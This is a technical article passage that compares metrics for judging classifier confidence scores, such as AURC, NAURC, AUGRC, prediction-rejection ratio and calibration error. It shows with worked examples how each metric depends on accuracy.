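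Ding and colleagues were partly right, though, because E-AURC can also reward extra errors. An additional error raises AURC by the weight of its place in the ranking. It also raises the floor, by the weight of the place where a perfect ordering would put it, just below the remaining correct predictions. If the new error ranks lower than that place, the floor rises more than AURC does, and E-AURC improves. This is what happens in DenseNet-m, the imaginary network whose least confident correct predictions become errors. Computed from the published figures, in percent, E-AURC improves from 0.326 with no additional errors to 0.317 with 20 and 0.290 with 100. (The published AURC for 300 additional errors implies a slight rise to 0.301. The definition rules this out, so that figure cannot be quite consistent with the others.)

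### Dividing by the range

Cattelan and Silva fix the random end as well. They divide E-AURC by the value that a random score would get on the same classifier:

NAURC = (AURC − r − a ln a) / (−a ln a).

A perfect confidence score now gets 0 and a random one gets 1, whatever the classifier's accuracy. A value of 0.4 means the confidence score gives 60% of the possible improvement over random ordering.

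Galil and colleagues recommended AUROC for comparing classifiers of different accuracy, but Cattelan and Silva prefer a metric that ranks confidence scores in the same order as AURC when the classifier is fixed. Many confidence scores have a tunable setting, and choosing it to maximize AUROC can produce a worse risk-coverage curve than choosing it to minimize AURC. For a single classifier, NAURC is AURC shifted and rescaled by constants, so the setting with the best NAURC also has the best AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses the same formula, under the name relative AURC, to separate the quality of the score from the model's error rate.

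Cattelan and Silva describe NAURC as insensitive to accuracy. This is exactly true for perfect and random scores, but real scores fall between the two. The score in the two-level example does too, with an AUROC of 0.80 at every accuracy. Its values are as follows.

| Accuracy | AURC, perfect score | AURC, two-level score | AURC, random score | E-AURC, two-level score | NAURC, two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
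| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 0.117 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.339 | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.165 | 0.46 |

As accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, E-AURC more than triples, while NAURC rises by about an eighth. NAURC is the better correction, but a NAURC difference of 0.04 between classifiers this far apart in accuracy may not reflect any difference in the quality of their confidence scores. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of predictions kept, and accuracy affects both. The shape of the risk-coverage curve therefore depends on accuracy, and rescaling the area under the curve cannot remove that dependence.

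Whether NAURC rises or falls as accuracy falls depends on where the errors are in the confidence ranking. Suppose that a tenth of a classifier's errors score above all its correct predictions, and the other nine tenths score below them all. AUROC is 0.90 at any accuracy, but NAURC is 0.58 at 90% accuracy and 0.49 at 60%, so the more accurate classifier looks worse. This bias is the opposite of the one in the previous example, and a reader who knows only a classifier's accuracy and NAURC can't tell which applies.

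Something like the second example can happen in practice. Benchmarks contain some wrongly labelled images, so a good classifier may confidently give the right answer and have it marked as an error. Traub and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10 when they compared Deep Gamblers, a network trained with an option to abstain, with a network that used Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC. Its AURC was worse, mainly because of a few very confident errors. Only four of its 446 errors fell within roughly the top 27% of its confidence ranking, but they were enough to raise the risk-coverage curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

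Neither correction helps here. The more accurate network has a lower floor, so subtracting the floor increases its disadvantage, and dividing by its smaller range increases it further. Traub and colleagues object that NAURC has the same faults as AURC, and they propose an area metric, AUGRC, that gives confident errors less weight.

These problems matter when researchers use NAURC to compare classifiers. Cattelan and Silva found that the more accurate of their 84 ImageNet classifiers tended to have better NAURC, even after tuning. They interpret this to mean that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. That may well be true, but the table shows that NAURC can improve with accuracy even when AUROC stays the same.

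### A score for networks trained with privacy

In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) studied whether differential privacy damages a classifier's confidence score beyond its effect on accuracy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the trained network. Training achieves this by limiting the influence of each example and adding random noise. A parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy and usually lower accuracy, so they had to compare classifiers whose accuracies differed.

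Stopping the less private networks early, once their accuracy matches that of the most private one, does not work as a control. Each training step uses up some of the privacy allowance, so a network that stops early is more private than intended. The researcher would then be comparing networks with similar privacy.

Rabanser and colleagues instead measure how far each network falls short of the best selective accuracy that its overall accuracy, a, allows. This upper bound is 1 for coverage up to a, and a/c for a higher coverage c. Their accuracy-normalized score is the area between the bound and the network's selective accuracy as coverage varies, so lower is better.

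Despite its name, this is the same quantity as E-AURC. Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk, and the bound is one minus the selective risk of a perfect ordering, since 1 − (1 − a/c) = a/c. The gap between the two accuracies therefore equals the gap between the two risks at every coverage, and the area of that gap is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering. The definition also approximates this area with a plain sum over coverage levels, but the sum grows with the number of levels unless it is multiplied by the spacing between them. A useless confidence score again gets −a ln a, which depends on the accuracy a, so this metric does not separate confidence from accuracy either.

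The paper reports the following values for the maximum softmax probability on four image collections.

| Data | No privacy | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.133 | 0.205 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.109 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy makes it harder for a network to identify its own correct predictions. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because E-AURC rises with the error rate over this sort of range anyway. For instance, if accuracy on FashionMNIST had fallen from 92% to 80%, NAURC would have improved slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23.

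The increase on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss in this way. The E-AURC of a random score is at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so a value of 0.205 implies a NAURC of at least 0.56. The network without privacy has a lower NAURC unless its accuracy is above about 96.5%. NAURC also changes with accuracy, but in the two-level example it rises only from 0.34 to 0.46 as accuracy falls from 90% to 30%. Strong privacy therefore probably harms the confidence score on CIFAR-10, though by less than the elevenfold increase in the table suggests.

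A small simulation in the same paper supports the conclusion more directly. Rabanser and colleagues trained simple two-class models on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from the other. All the private models misclassified the distant point, but those with stronger privacy were more confident in the wrong answer. So privacy can damage a confidence score without changing which predictions are wrong, at least for an extreme outlier.

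### Is a perfect ordering a sensible target?

E-AURC and NAURC both measure how far a confidence score is from one that ranks every correct prediction above every error. Geifman and colleagues call this second score optimal in hindsight, because building it requires knowing which predictions were wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, they define an optimal score as one that orders predictions by their probability of being wrong. The two definitions agree only if that probability is always 0 or 1.

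Some errors are unpredictable. The image may be too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, or the person who labelled it may have made a mistake. In the investment example, model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. If each prediction does have a 5% chance of being wrong, no better confidence score is possible with the available information. But the model's NAURC is 1, the same as for a random score.

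The two-level example illustrates the less extreme case. With 90% accuracy, a prediction is right 97% of the time when the score is high and 69% of the time when it is low. If nothing else about an input helps predict whether the classifier is right, no score could do better, yet the NAURC is 0.34. If a closer look at the inputs would have revealed every error, the same 0.34 would reflect a real failure of the score, so NAURC alone can't distinguish the two situations.

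Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to break the distance down into its causes. They define the selective classification gap as the difference between the upper bound and the achieved accuracy at a given coverage, and state that its area over all coverages equals E-AURC. They argue that the gap is at most the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it is meant to measure | Suggested remedy |
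|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | How often even the best possible prediction would be wrong | Repeated labels, losses that tolerate label noise |
| Approximation error | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible prediction | A larger network, or one trained to imitate a stronger network |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by keeping the wrong inputs | Scores that use more information about each input, ensembles |
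| Statistical error | Chance variation, shrinking with the square root of the test set's size | More data |
| Optimisation and shift | Imperfect training, and differences between training and test data | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

Suppose the system keeps half of the inputs. The ranking error is the classifier's average probability of being right on the half where it is most likely to be right, minus its average probability of being right on the half the system keeps. This error is zero if the score orders inputs by the classifier's true probability of being right on them, even when some of the classifier's mistakes are unpredictable.

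The bound as printed is incorrect because of how it defines approximation error. For two classes, the definition averages the absolute difference between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability that the true class is class 1. These probabilities are equal whenever the classifier predicts class 1, so those predictions add nothing to the term, however bad they are. For example, a classifier that always predicts class 1 when the true chance of class 1 is only 10% has an accuracy of 10%. At a coverage of 10% or less, a perfect ordering would achieve 100% accuracy and the classifier achieves 10%, so the gap is 0.9. With no shift in the data and a test set large enough to make chance variation negligible, the bound would limit this gap to about 0.1, because the Bayes noise term is 0.1 and the ranking and approximation terms are both zero.

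The mistake can be fixed while keeping the main idea. At every coverage, the gap is exactly the sum of the ranking error and the difference between the upper bound and the accuracy of the best ordering by probability. Changing the score cannot remove this second part as long as the classifier and the information about each input stay the same. The second part is at most the sum of two averages over the inputs that the best ordering would keep: the error probability of the best possible prediction and the classifier's shortfall from that prediction. In the example above, these averages are 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to the gap of 0.9.

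E-AURC mixes ranking error, the part relevant to judging a confidence score, with an unavoidable part. The unavoidable part cancels when we compare two scores for one classifier, because it is the same for both, but it doesn't cancel between classifiers. Suppose that 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and that two classifiers with 90% and 95% accuracy both confidently give the true answer on those images. The mislabelled images then make up 30% of the first classifier's errors and 60% of the second's. The more accurate classifier has a larger share of errors that no score could be expected to catch, which may make its score look worse.

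Estimating the unavoidable part requires knowing the probability that each prediction is right, but most test sets have just one label per image. Several independent labels per image would help with label noise, but we still couldn't tell from them whether the classifier's other mistakes were predictable.

### What the experiments on the gap establish

Rabanser and Papernot test the first two terms by varying noise and network size, and they find that the gap grows with noise and is larger for weaker models. Their simplest data set consists of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They add noise by spreading the crescents into each other, and fit models ranging from logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, to a small neural network. They also compare a small convolutional network with two larger ones on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-100 and a collection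 of car models. To pick out the images on which people disagree most, they use versions of the CIFAR collections with new human labels.

These results fit the decomposition, but noise and small networks also reduce accuracy. In the two-level example, the area of the gap rises from 0.032 to 0.117 as accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, while AUROC stays the same. Lower accuracy should therefore widen the gap even if the scores separated right from wrong predictions equally well, and the experiments do not show how much of the increase is due to lower accuracy.

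The same difficulty affects the tests with shifted data. Rabanser and Papernot distorted the crescents, added increasingly severe corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap widened as the shift became more severe, which they took as a sign that abstaining no longer isolates the easy inputs. Cattelan and Silva saw NAURC deteriorate similarly on shifted ImageNet images, but attributed it to the fall in accuracy.

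Their test of temperature scaling is easier to interpret. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by one constant before the softmax step. The predicted classes don't change, so accuracy, label noise and the perfect ordering stay the same, and any change in E-AURC must come from the ranking. With three or more classes, the ranking can change. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have top probabilities of 0.58 and 0.51, and dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes these to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses their order. In their experiments with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left E-AURC almost unchanged.

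In the same experiments, ensembles of five networks reduced E-AURC the most, and Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to better ranking. But averaging networks also changes some predictions and usually raises accuracy, so part of the reduction may be unrelated to the confidence score.

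## How much of a difference comes from accuracy and how much from the score?

NAURC depends on accuracy because it uses selective risk, which divides the number of errors among the kept predictions by the number of predictions kept. Traub and colleagues propose generalized risk instead, which divides the same errors by the number of all inputs, including those for which the system withholds its prediction. In the two-level example, keeping only the high-score predictions gives the 90% classifier a selective risk of 2.7% and a generalized risk of 2% (20 errors in 1,000 inputs). The 60% classifier has a selective risk of 14.3% and a generalized risk of 8%.

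Selective risk is the chance that an answer the system has given is wrong, which is what a patient would want to know after receiving a diagnosis. Generalized risk is the chance that the system will answer the next input and get it wrong, which is called a silent failure. Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk suits a fixed threshold, but that an average over all thresholds should use generalized risk. Their metric, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better.

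### Drawing two predictions

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. To see why, draw two predictions at random, one after the other, and use the score of the first as the threshold. Averaging over such thresholds is the same as averaging over coverage, so AUGRC is the probability that the second prediction is wrong and ranks above the first. There are two ways for this to happen:

- The first prediction is correct and the second is wrong, which has probability a(1 − a), and the wrong one ranks higher, which has probability 1 − AUROC.
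- Both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)², and the second ranks higher, which happens half the time.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The two-level score, with its AUROC of 0.80, therefore has an AUGRC of 0.023 at 90% accuracy and 0.128 at 60%. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that both predictions are wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks a correct one. Without the order of the draws, that probability is twice the AUGRC.)

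### Splitting the gap between two systems

Suppose system A has an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.80, while system B has an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.90. A makes fewer errors, but B's confidence score is better at separating its errors from its correct predictions. The formula gives the AUGRC of both systems and of two hypothetical ones, one with A's accuracy and B's AUROC, the other with B's accuracy and A's AUROC.

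| | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.80 | 0.023 (system A) | 0.052 |
| AUROC 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.036 (system B) |

B is worse by 0.013. If we go from A to B by changing accuracy first, the lower accuracy adds 0.029 and the better ranking then takes away 0.016. If we change the ranking first, it takes away only 0.009, and the lower accuracy then adds 0.022. The total is 0.013 in either order, but the contributions of accuracy and ranking differ because a better ranking helps more when there are more errors.

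Neither order is more correct, so averaging their results is a reasonable compromise. With this average, called the Shapley value in game theory, accuracy contributes +0.0255 and ranking −0.0125. B's better score offsets about half the harm from its extra errors.

The split is less meaningful if the hypothetical systems in the other two cells are unrealistic. It assumes that a classifier could lose ten points of accuracy with no change in AUROC, which may not be true of real classifiers.

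AUGRC fixes how much accuracy is worth relative to ranking, as does AURC, which Jaeger and colleagues recommended partly for this reason. Near system A, one point of accuracy is worth about three points of AUROC. For a system with the same AUROC but 99% accuracy, it is worth about 21 points. System B would need an AUROC of 0.98 to match A's AUGRC. An operator who weighs errors and abstentions in a particular way may well want a different tradeoff between accuracy and ranking.

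### The weight of a confident error

With n predictions, an error at rank i adds (n − i + ½)/n² to AUGRC and about ln(n/i)/n to AURC. The AUGRC weight falls linearly from the top of the ranking to the bottom, while the AURC weight rises steeply near the top. (The AUGRC weight is misprinted in the appendix of Traub and colleagues, with −1 where it should be +1.) For a test set of 10,000, the weights are as follows.

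| Place of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00098 | 0.00010 |
| 10 | 0.00070 | 0.00010 |
| 100 | 0.00046 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00023 | 0.00009 |
| 5,000 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

An error in tenth place costs as much AURC as ten errors halfway down. In AUGRC it costs as much as two.

Traub and colleagues require a metric to improve whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. The formula for AUGRC guarantees this. Their toy example of 20 predictions shows that AURC does not meet the requirement, although ten predictions are enough to show it.

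| Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The first two systems have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The third system has worse accuracy and AUROC than the first, but its AURC is better because the first system's most confident prediction is wrong.

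This happens in the CIFAR-10 comparison, where Deep Gamblers beat Monte Carlo dropout on accuracy and AUROC but not on AURC. In the full benchmark, which averages over five training runs, Deep Gamblers ranks eighth and Monte Carlo dropout fifth among 13 scores by AURC. By AUGRC, Deep Gamblers ranks third and Monte Carlo dropout seventh.

Whether AURC should favour Monte Carlo dropout here depends on what the operator needs, so Traub and colleagues go too far in saying that it does so "erroneously". In the table above, an operator who answers at most three of the ten inputs makes no errors with the third system and one with the first, so AURC's ranking is right for that operator. From five answers upwards, the first system makes fewer errors. Both metrics improve whenever an error disappears or moves down the ranking, but AURC gives more weight to low coverage. The argument for AUGRC is stronger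 when the most confident errors come from wrong labels, as several did on CIFAR-10, because AURC then puts its largest weights on labelling mistakes in the test set.

### Does the choice change the winner?

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections, including wildlife camera photographs and microscope images of tissue. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. To check that this was not due to the particular choice of test images, they averaged the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. Most differences between scores were statistically significant under either metric.

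AURC and AUGRC rank the scores differently, but some of the changes in rank reflect tiny differences. On the BREEDS collection, the top class probability averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs falls from third place under AURC to seventh under AUGRC. Its AUGRC is 0.00689, compared with 0.00686 for the score in fourth place. The significance tests do not show whether such a gap matters, because they treat the 500 resamples as the data, so drawing more resamples can make even a negligible difference significant.

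Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, three of the four researchers who recommended AURC in 2022, were also among the seven who proposed AUGRC. Others have since used AUGRC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports it alongside AURC. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, uses it to study how many labels a researcher must collect to find the best of several systems.

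Kuboyama's results suggest that comparing classifiers by AUGRC takes more labels than comparing them by accuracy. If two classifiers make the same prediction on an input, its label cannot affect which of them is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because the classifiers may rank that prediction differently. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the inputs on which the classifiers disagreed settled every comparison of accuracy and none of AUGRC. When Kuboyama compared several scores for pretrained image classifiers, finding the exact winner required 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels.

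When all errors are weighted equally, AUGRC shares a limitation with AURC: it has the same value whether an error at a given position in the confidence ranking is harmless or disastrous. *UtilityBench* shows this by extending its proof about losses to any metric that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers. Generalized risk can use graded losses instead, but the formula relating AUGRC to AUROC then no longer applies.

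### Small test sets

A test set gives only an estimate of a system's AURC on all the inputs it might meet. Zhou and colleagues show that most of the difficulty in estimating it comes from the weights at the top of the ranking. In the whole population, an error has a weight of −ln x, where x is the share of predictions ranked above it, and x can only be estimated from a test set. With 10,000 predictions, the weight of an error halfway down the ranking is 0.69, with a typical uncertainty of 0.01. The weight of the top prediction is 9.8, with an uncertainty of 1.3 that a larger test set does not reduce.

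AURC divides each weight by n, so the estimate still converges. Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of ln(n)/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 predictions reduces this bound about sevenfold. The paper's abstract gives a faster rate, which the proof does not support. In the paper's experiments on images and product reviews, estimates from random batches of 8 to 1,024 predictions approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew.

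The rule for computing the area affects AUGRC on small test sets. Kuboyama joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines, which makes the formula with AUROC exact. Under this rule, the ten predictions worked by hand earlier, with an AUROC of 0.75, have an AUGRC of 0.06 for the 80% classifier and 0.14 for the 60% one. Averaging the generalized risk after each prediction instead gives 0.07 and 0.16, because it adds the error rate divided by 2n. This penalises the less accurate classifier slightly more, and Kuboyama warns that it can change a close comparison. It cannot change a comparison between two scores for the same classifier, because both have the same number of errors.

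### Tied scores

Ties can matter much more. The two-level example is an extreme case, since it has only two distinct scores. The 90% classifier has an AURC of 0.010 if the software happens to list the correct predictions first within each group, and 0.118 if it lists the errors first. The earlier value of 0.037 follows *ShiftGuard* in averaging over random orders. Kuboyama does the same for AUGRC by giving every prediction in a tied group the average weight of the places the group occupies, which matches the convention that ties count half in AUROC.

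Accuracy at a single coverage can also depend on how tied scores are ordered. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested a system that links mentions of diseases in text to entries in a medical vocabulary. At 10% coverage, the system answers about 1,270 of 12,741 mentions, but 808 mentions were tied at the cutoff score. The reported accuracy of 92.2% was the highest that any ordering of those ties could give.

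### Taking accuracy out leads back to AUROC

Subtracting the AUGRC of a perfect ordering does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. A perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1, so its AUGRC is (1 − a)²/2, and subtracting this leaves (1 − AUROC) a (1 − a). Traub and colleagues call this remainder a pure ranking measure, rescaled by the probability of drawing a correct and a wrong prediction. That probability, a (1 − a), still depends on accuracy. In the two-level example, the remainder is 0.018 at 90% accuracy and 0.048 at 60%.

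A random score has an AUROC of 0.5, so its remainder is a(1 − a)/2. Dividing a score's remainder by this value, as NAURC does for AURC, cancels the accuracy terms and gives 2(1 − AUROC), which is AUROC on a different scale.

*One Score, Two Decisions* shows what this means when accuracy is equal. It compares two confidence scores for a system that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases: the raw score of the top candidate, and its lead over the runner-up. Both scores are applied to the same diagnoses, so AUGRC must rank them in the same order as AUROC and is not an independent check. On the rarest diseases, where the system is right 25.4% of the time, the lead has an AUGRC of 0.317 and the raw score 0.343. A perfect confidence score would have an AUGRC of 0.278. By the formula, the lead and the raw score have AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.66. The difference looks much smaller in AUGRC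 because the system's many errors account for most of both values.

When the classifiers differ, the ranking part of AUGRC has the same problem as AUROC, because it can improve when errors are easier to detect, even if the confidence score is no better. DenseNet-m's additional errors, for example, raise AUROC although no user benefits. AUGRC as a measure of the whole system still puts these networks in the right order. Computed from the published accuracy and AUROC, it worsens from 0.0039 with no additional errors to 0.0043 with 300. But splitting this difference in the same way as for systems A and B attributes +0.0029 to accuracy and −0.0025 to ranking. The altered network therefore appears to rank much better, even though every confidence score is the same as before.

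### The prediction-rejection ratio

Language-model researchers often use another metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, which has two versions under the same name. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) consider a system that passes its most doubtful outputs to a human, who always supplies the correct answer. They plot the error rate over all inputs against the share passed on. With a random score, this error rate falls in a straight line to zero. With a perfect score, it reaches zero as soon as the human has received every wrong output. The ratio is the area between the random curve and the actual one, divided by the area between the random curve and the perfect one. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a random one.

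The errors that remain in this setup are the outputs that are both wrong and kept, so the curve shows generalized risk. With right-or-wrong labels, the ratio is

(r/2 − AUGRC) / (r/2 − r²/2) = 2 AUROC − 1.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* defines the ratio in the same way. Malinin and Gales point out that it does not depend on classification performance, so it can be used to compare models with different error rates. This is true to the same extent as for AUROC, because the two contain the same information. In credit scoring, the same metric is called the Gini coefficient. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) gives it both as 2 AUROC − 1 and as a ratio of two areas.

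The version now common for language models uses a different curve. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for uncertainty estimation, and its later benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), plot the average quality of the outputs that remain after rejection, with no human filling in the rejected ones. With right-or-wrong labels, average quality is one minus selective risk, and the ratio becomes 1 − NAURC. Both works credit the metric to a 2017 paper by Malinin and colleagues, as does *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which also averages over the remaining outputs.

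*PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, uses this version and says that the normalisation makes the metric independent of base accuracy. As with NAURC, the metric is independent of base accuracy only for perfect and random scores.

Another variant stops at a rejection rate of 50%. *ReDAct* (2026) uses this limit because rejecting more can inflate the quality of what remains. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also mentions reports of artefacts beyond that point, probably because the average then covers few outputs, and AURC gives single errors their largest weights there. The two-level score, whose AUROC is always 0.80, has the following ratios.

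| Accuracy | Generalized risk | Selective risk | Selective risk, up to 50% rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

In this example, stopping at 50% makes the ratio almost constant between 60% and 90% accuracy, but clearly higher at 30% accuracy. The ratio for the full selective-risk curve changes in the opposite direction. A paper that reports a ratio of 0.60 therefore has to specify which curve it used. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) specifies that it keeps the original curve, and notes that random rejection gives a falling line on this curve but a flat line on an accuracy-rejection curve.

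In many language tasks, outputs aren't simply right or wrong. Malinin and Gales measure the quality of each translated or transcribed sentence on a scale, so the link to AUROC no longer holds. The shape of the perfect curve also varies with the data. In their speech recognition tests on recorded books, most transcripts were nearly perfect and a few were very bad, so passing on a few sentences could remove much of the error. The translation errors were spread more evenly, and even a perfect score did little better than a random one.

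Ties also need careful handling, particularly when a score takes only a few values. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied responses in the order of the input file, so shuffling the file could change the ratio. It also assigns a quality of one to the empty set left when the system rejects everything. This doesn't affect the ratio, because the random, actual and perfect curves all end at that point and its contribution cancels when one subtracts their areas.

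## Do calibration error and probability scores separate confidence from accuracy?

Unlike AUROC, AURC and AUGRC, calibration depends on the scores' numerical values. A classifier with 60% accuracy can be as well calibrated as one with 90% accuracy, so one might expect a calibration metric not to depend on accuracy.

The usual metric is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions:

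ECE = Σ (n_j / n) |acc_j − conf_j|,

where n_j is the number of predictions in bin j and n is the total. Galil and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. Bins are necessary because almost every prediction has its own confidence value, and a single prediction can only be right or wrong. (Galil and colleagues print the formula in two lines, and the first wrongly takes the absolute gap for each prediction instead of each bin. It would give model A in the investment example an error of 0.095 instead of 0.)

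The number of bins can change ECE a great deal on a small test set. For the ten predictions worked by hand earlier, a single bin gives an ECE of 0.009 for the 80% classifier and 0.191 for the 60% one. Bins of width 0.1 give 0.177 and 0.211, which removes most of the difference between the classifiers.

When every prediction has a confidence equal to the classifier's accuracy, as in model A, all predictions fall in one bin, and the bin's average confidence equals its accuracy. ECE is then 0 at any accuracy, even though a constant score cannot rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that a score can be used to find errors.

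### A calibrated score on a less accurate classifier

Galil and colleagues write that, because of binning, overall accuracy doesn't affect ECE the way it affects the Brier score. They are right that a classifier can reach zero ECE at any accuracy, but calibrated confidence scores generally don't stay calibrated when the accuracy changes.

In the two-level example, the 90% classifier has an ECE of 0 if it states its accuracy at each score level as its confidence. The 60% classifier can use the same score with the same two confidences:

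| Score | Stated confidence | Accuracy, 90% classifier | Accuracy, 60% classifier | Share of the 60% classifier's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 56% |
| Low | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 44% |

Its ECE is 0.56 × 0.12 + 0.44 × 0.42, or about 0.25. AUROC is still 0.80, and only accuracy has changed.

A high score is four times as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of being right by four. For the 90% classifier, the odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. For the 60% classifier, they rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, a probability of 0.86. The score provides the same evidence in both cases, but the probabilities differ because the starting odds depend on accuracy.

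Replacing the two confidences with 0.86 and 0.27 also reduces the ECE of the 60% classifier to zero. The original ECE therefore reflects confidences that have not been adjusted to this classifier. This is a defect for a user who reads them as probabilities, but it does not affect how well the score separates errors from correct predictions.

In an example from Ding and colleagues, ECE also depends on accuracy, even though the confidence score ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. Correct predictions all have a confidence of 1 and wrong ones a confidence of 0.9. They give the ECE as 0.9, but only the wrong predictions have a gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.9 times the error rate. It is 0.09 for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.36 for one with 60% accuracy.

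Experiments with real networks don't show a constant bias that one could subtract. Galil and colleagues found that accuracy and ECE were strongly correlated within families of classifiers, but the sign depended on the family. Larger and more accurate networks had worse ECE in the DLA family and better ECE in XCiT. When Ding and colleagues applied temperature scaling to DenseNets and WideResNets of different sizes, calibration error barely changed as the networks grew, although AURC improved. This is roughly what one would expect if refitting each network's confidences removes most of the effect of accuracy on ECE.

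### Crowded bins

Accuracy also affects ECE by changing how predictions are distributed across the bins. An accurate network gives most of its predictions a confidence close to 1, so most fall in the top bin. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Ding and colleagues prove that binning can therefore underestimate calibration error but never overestimate it, provided the true accuracy at each confidence is known.

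Their DenseNet, with 95.3% accuracy, has a gap between confidence and accuracy of only 2.15 percentage points in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Yet its predictions with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 are right only half the time. Equal-width bins can hide more of this miscalibration in an accurate classifier because its predictions are more crowded. Ding and colleagues propose adaptive binning, which uses narrower bins where predictions are dense. It produced about 13 bins on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, where the networks are less accurate and their confidences more spread out. ECE was only slightly higher than with ten equal-width bins, because the crowded region near 1 dominates the average with both methods. Adaptive binning therefore barely changes how classifiers compare on ECE.

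Sampling noise inflates ECE by an amount that depends on accuracy. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier. Because the sample is small, the gap between confidence and observed accuracy will average about 0.024 if predictions in the bin are right 90% of the time and about 0.039 if they are right 60% of the time. Ashukha and colleagues warn that ECE is biased by different amounts for different models, and consider it unreliable for comparing them.

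### Why better predictions improve the probability scores

Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true class. The investment example used its negative, so lower is better. The Brier score, also used there, sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Ashukha and colleagues divide this sum by the number of classes, so their values on CIFAR-10 are a tenth of the undivided ones.

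Ding and colleagues reject both as primary measures of calibration because they are designed to favour better predictions. An inaccurate classifier can't reach the best possible value, even if its confidence matches its accuracy, because that value requires a probability of 1 on the true class for every input. Two classifiers for ten classes illustrate this. Each has a constant confidence equal to its accuracy and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.

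| | 90% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Neither score can rank and both are perfectly calibrated, so the entire difference in the last two rows comes from accuracy.

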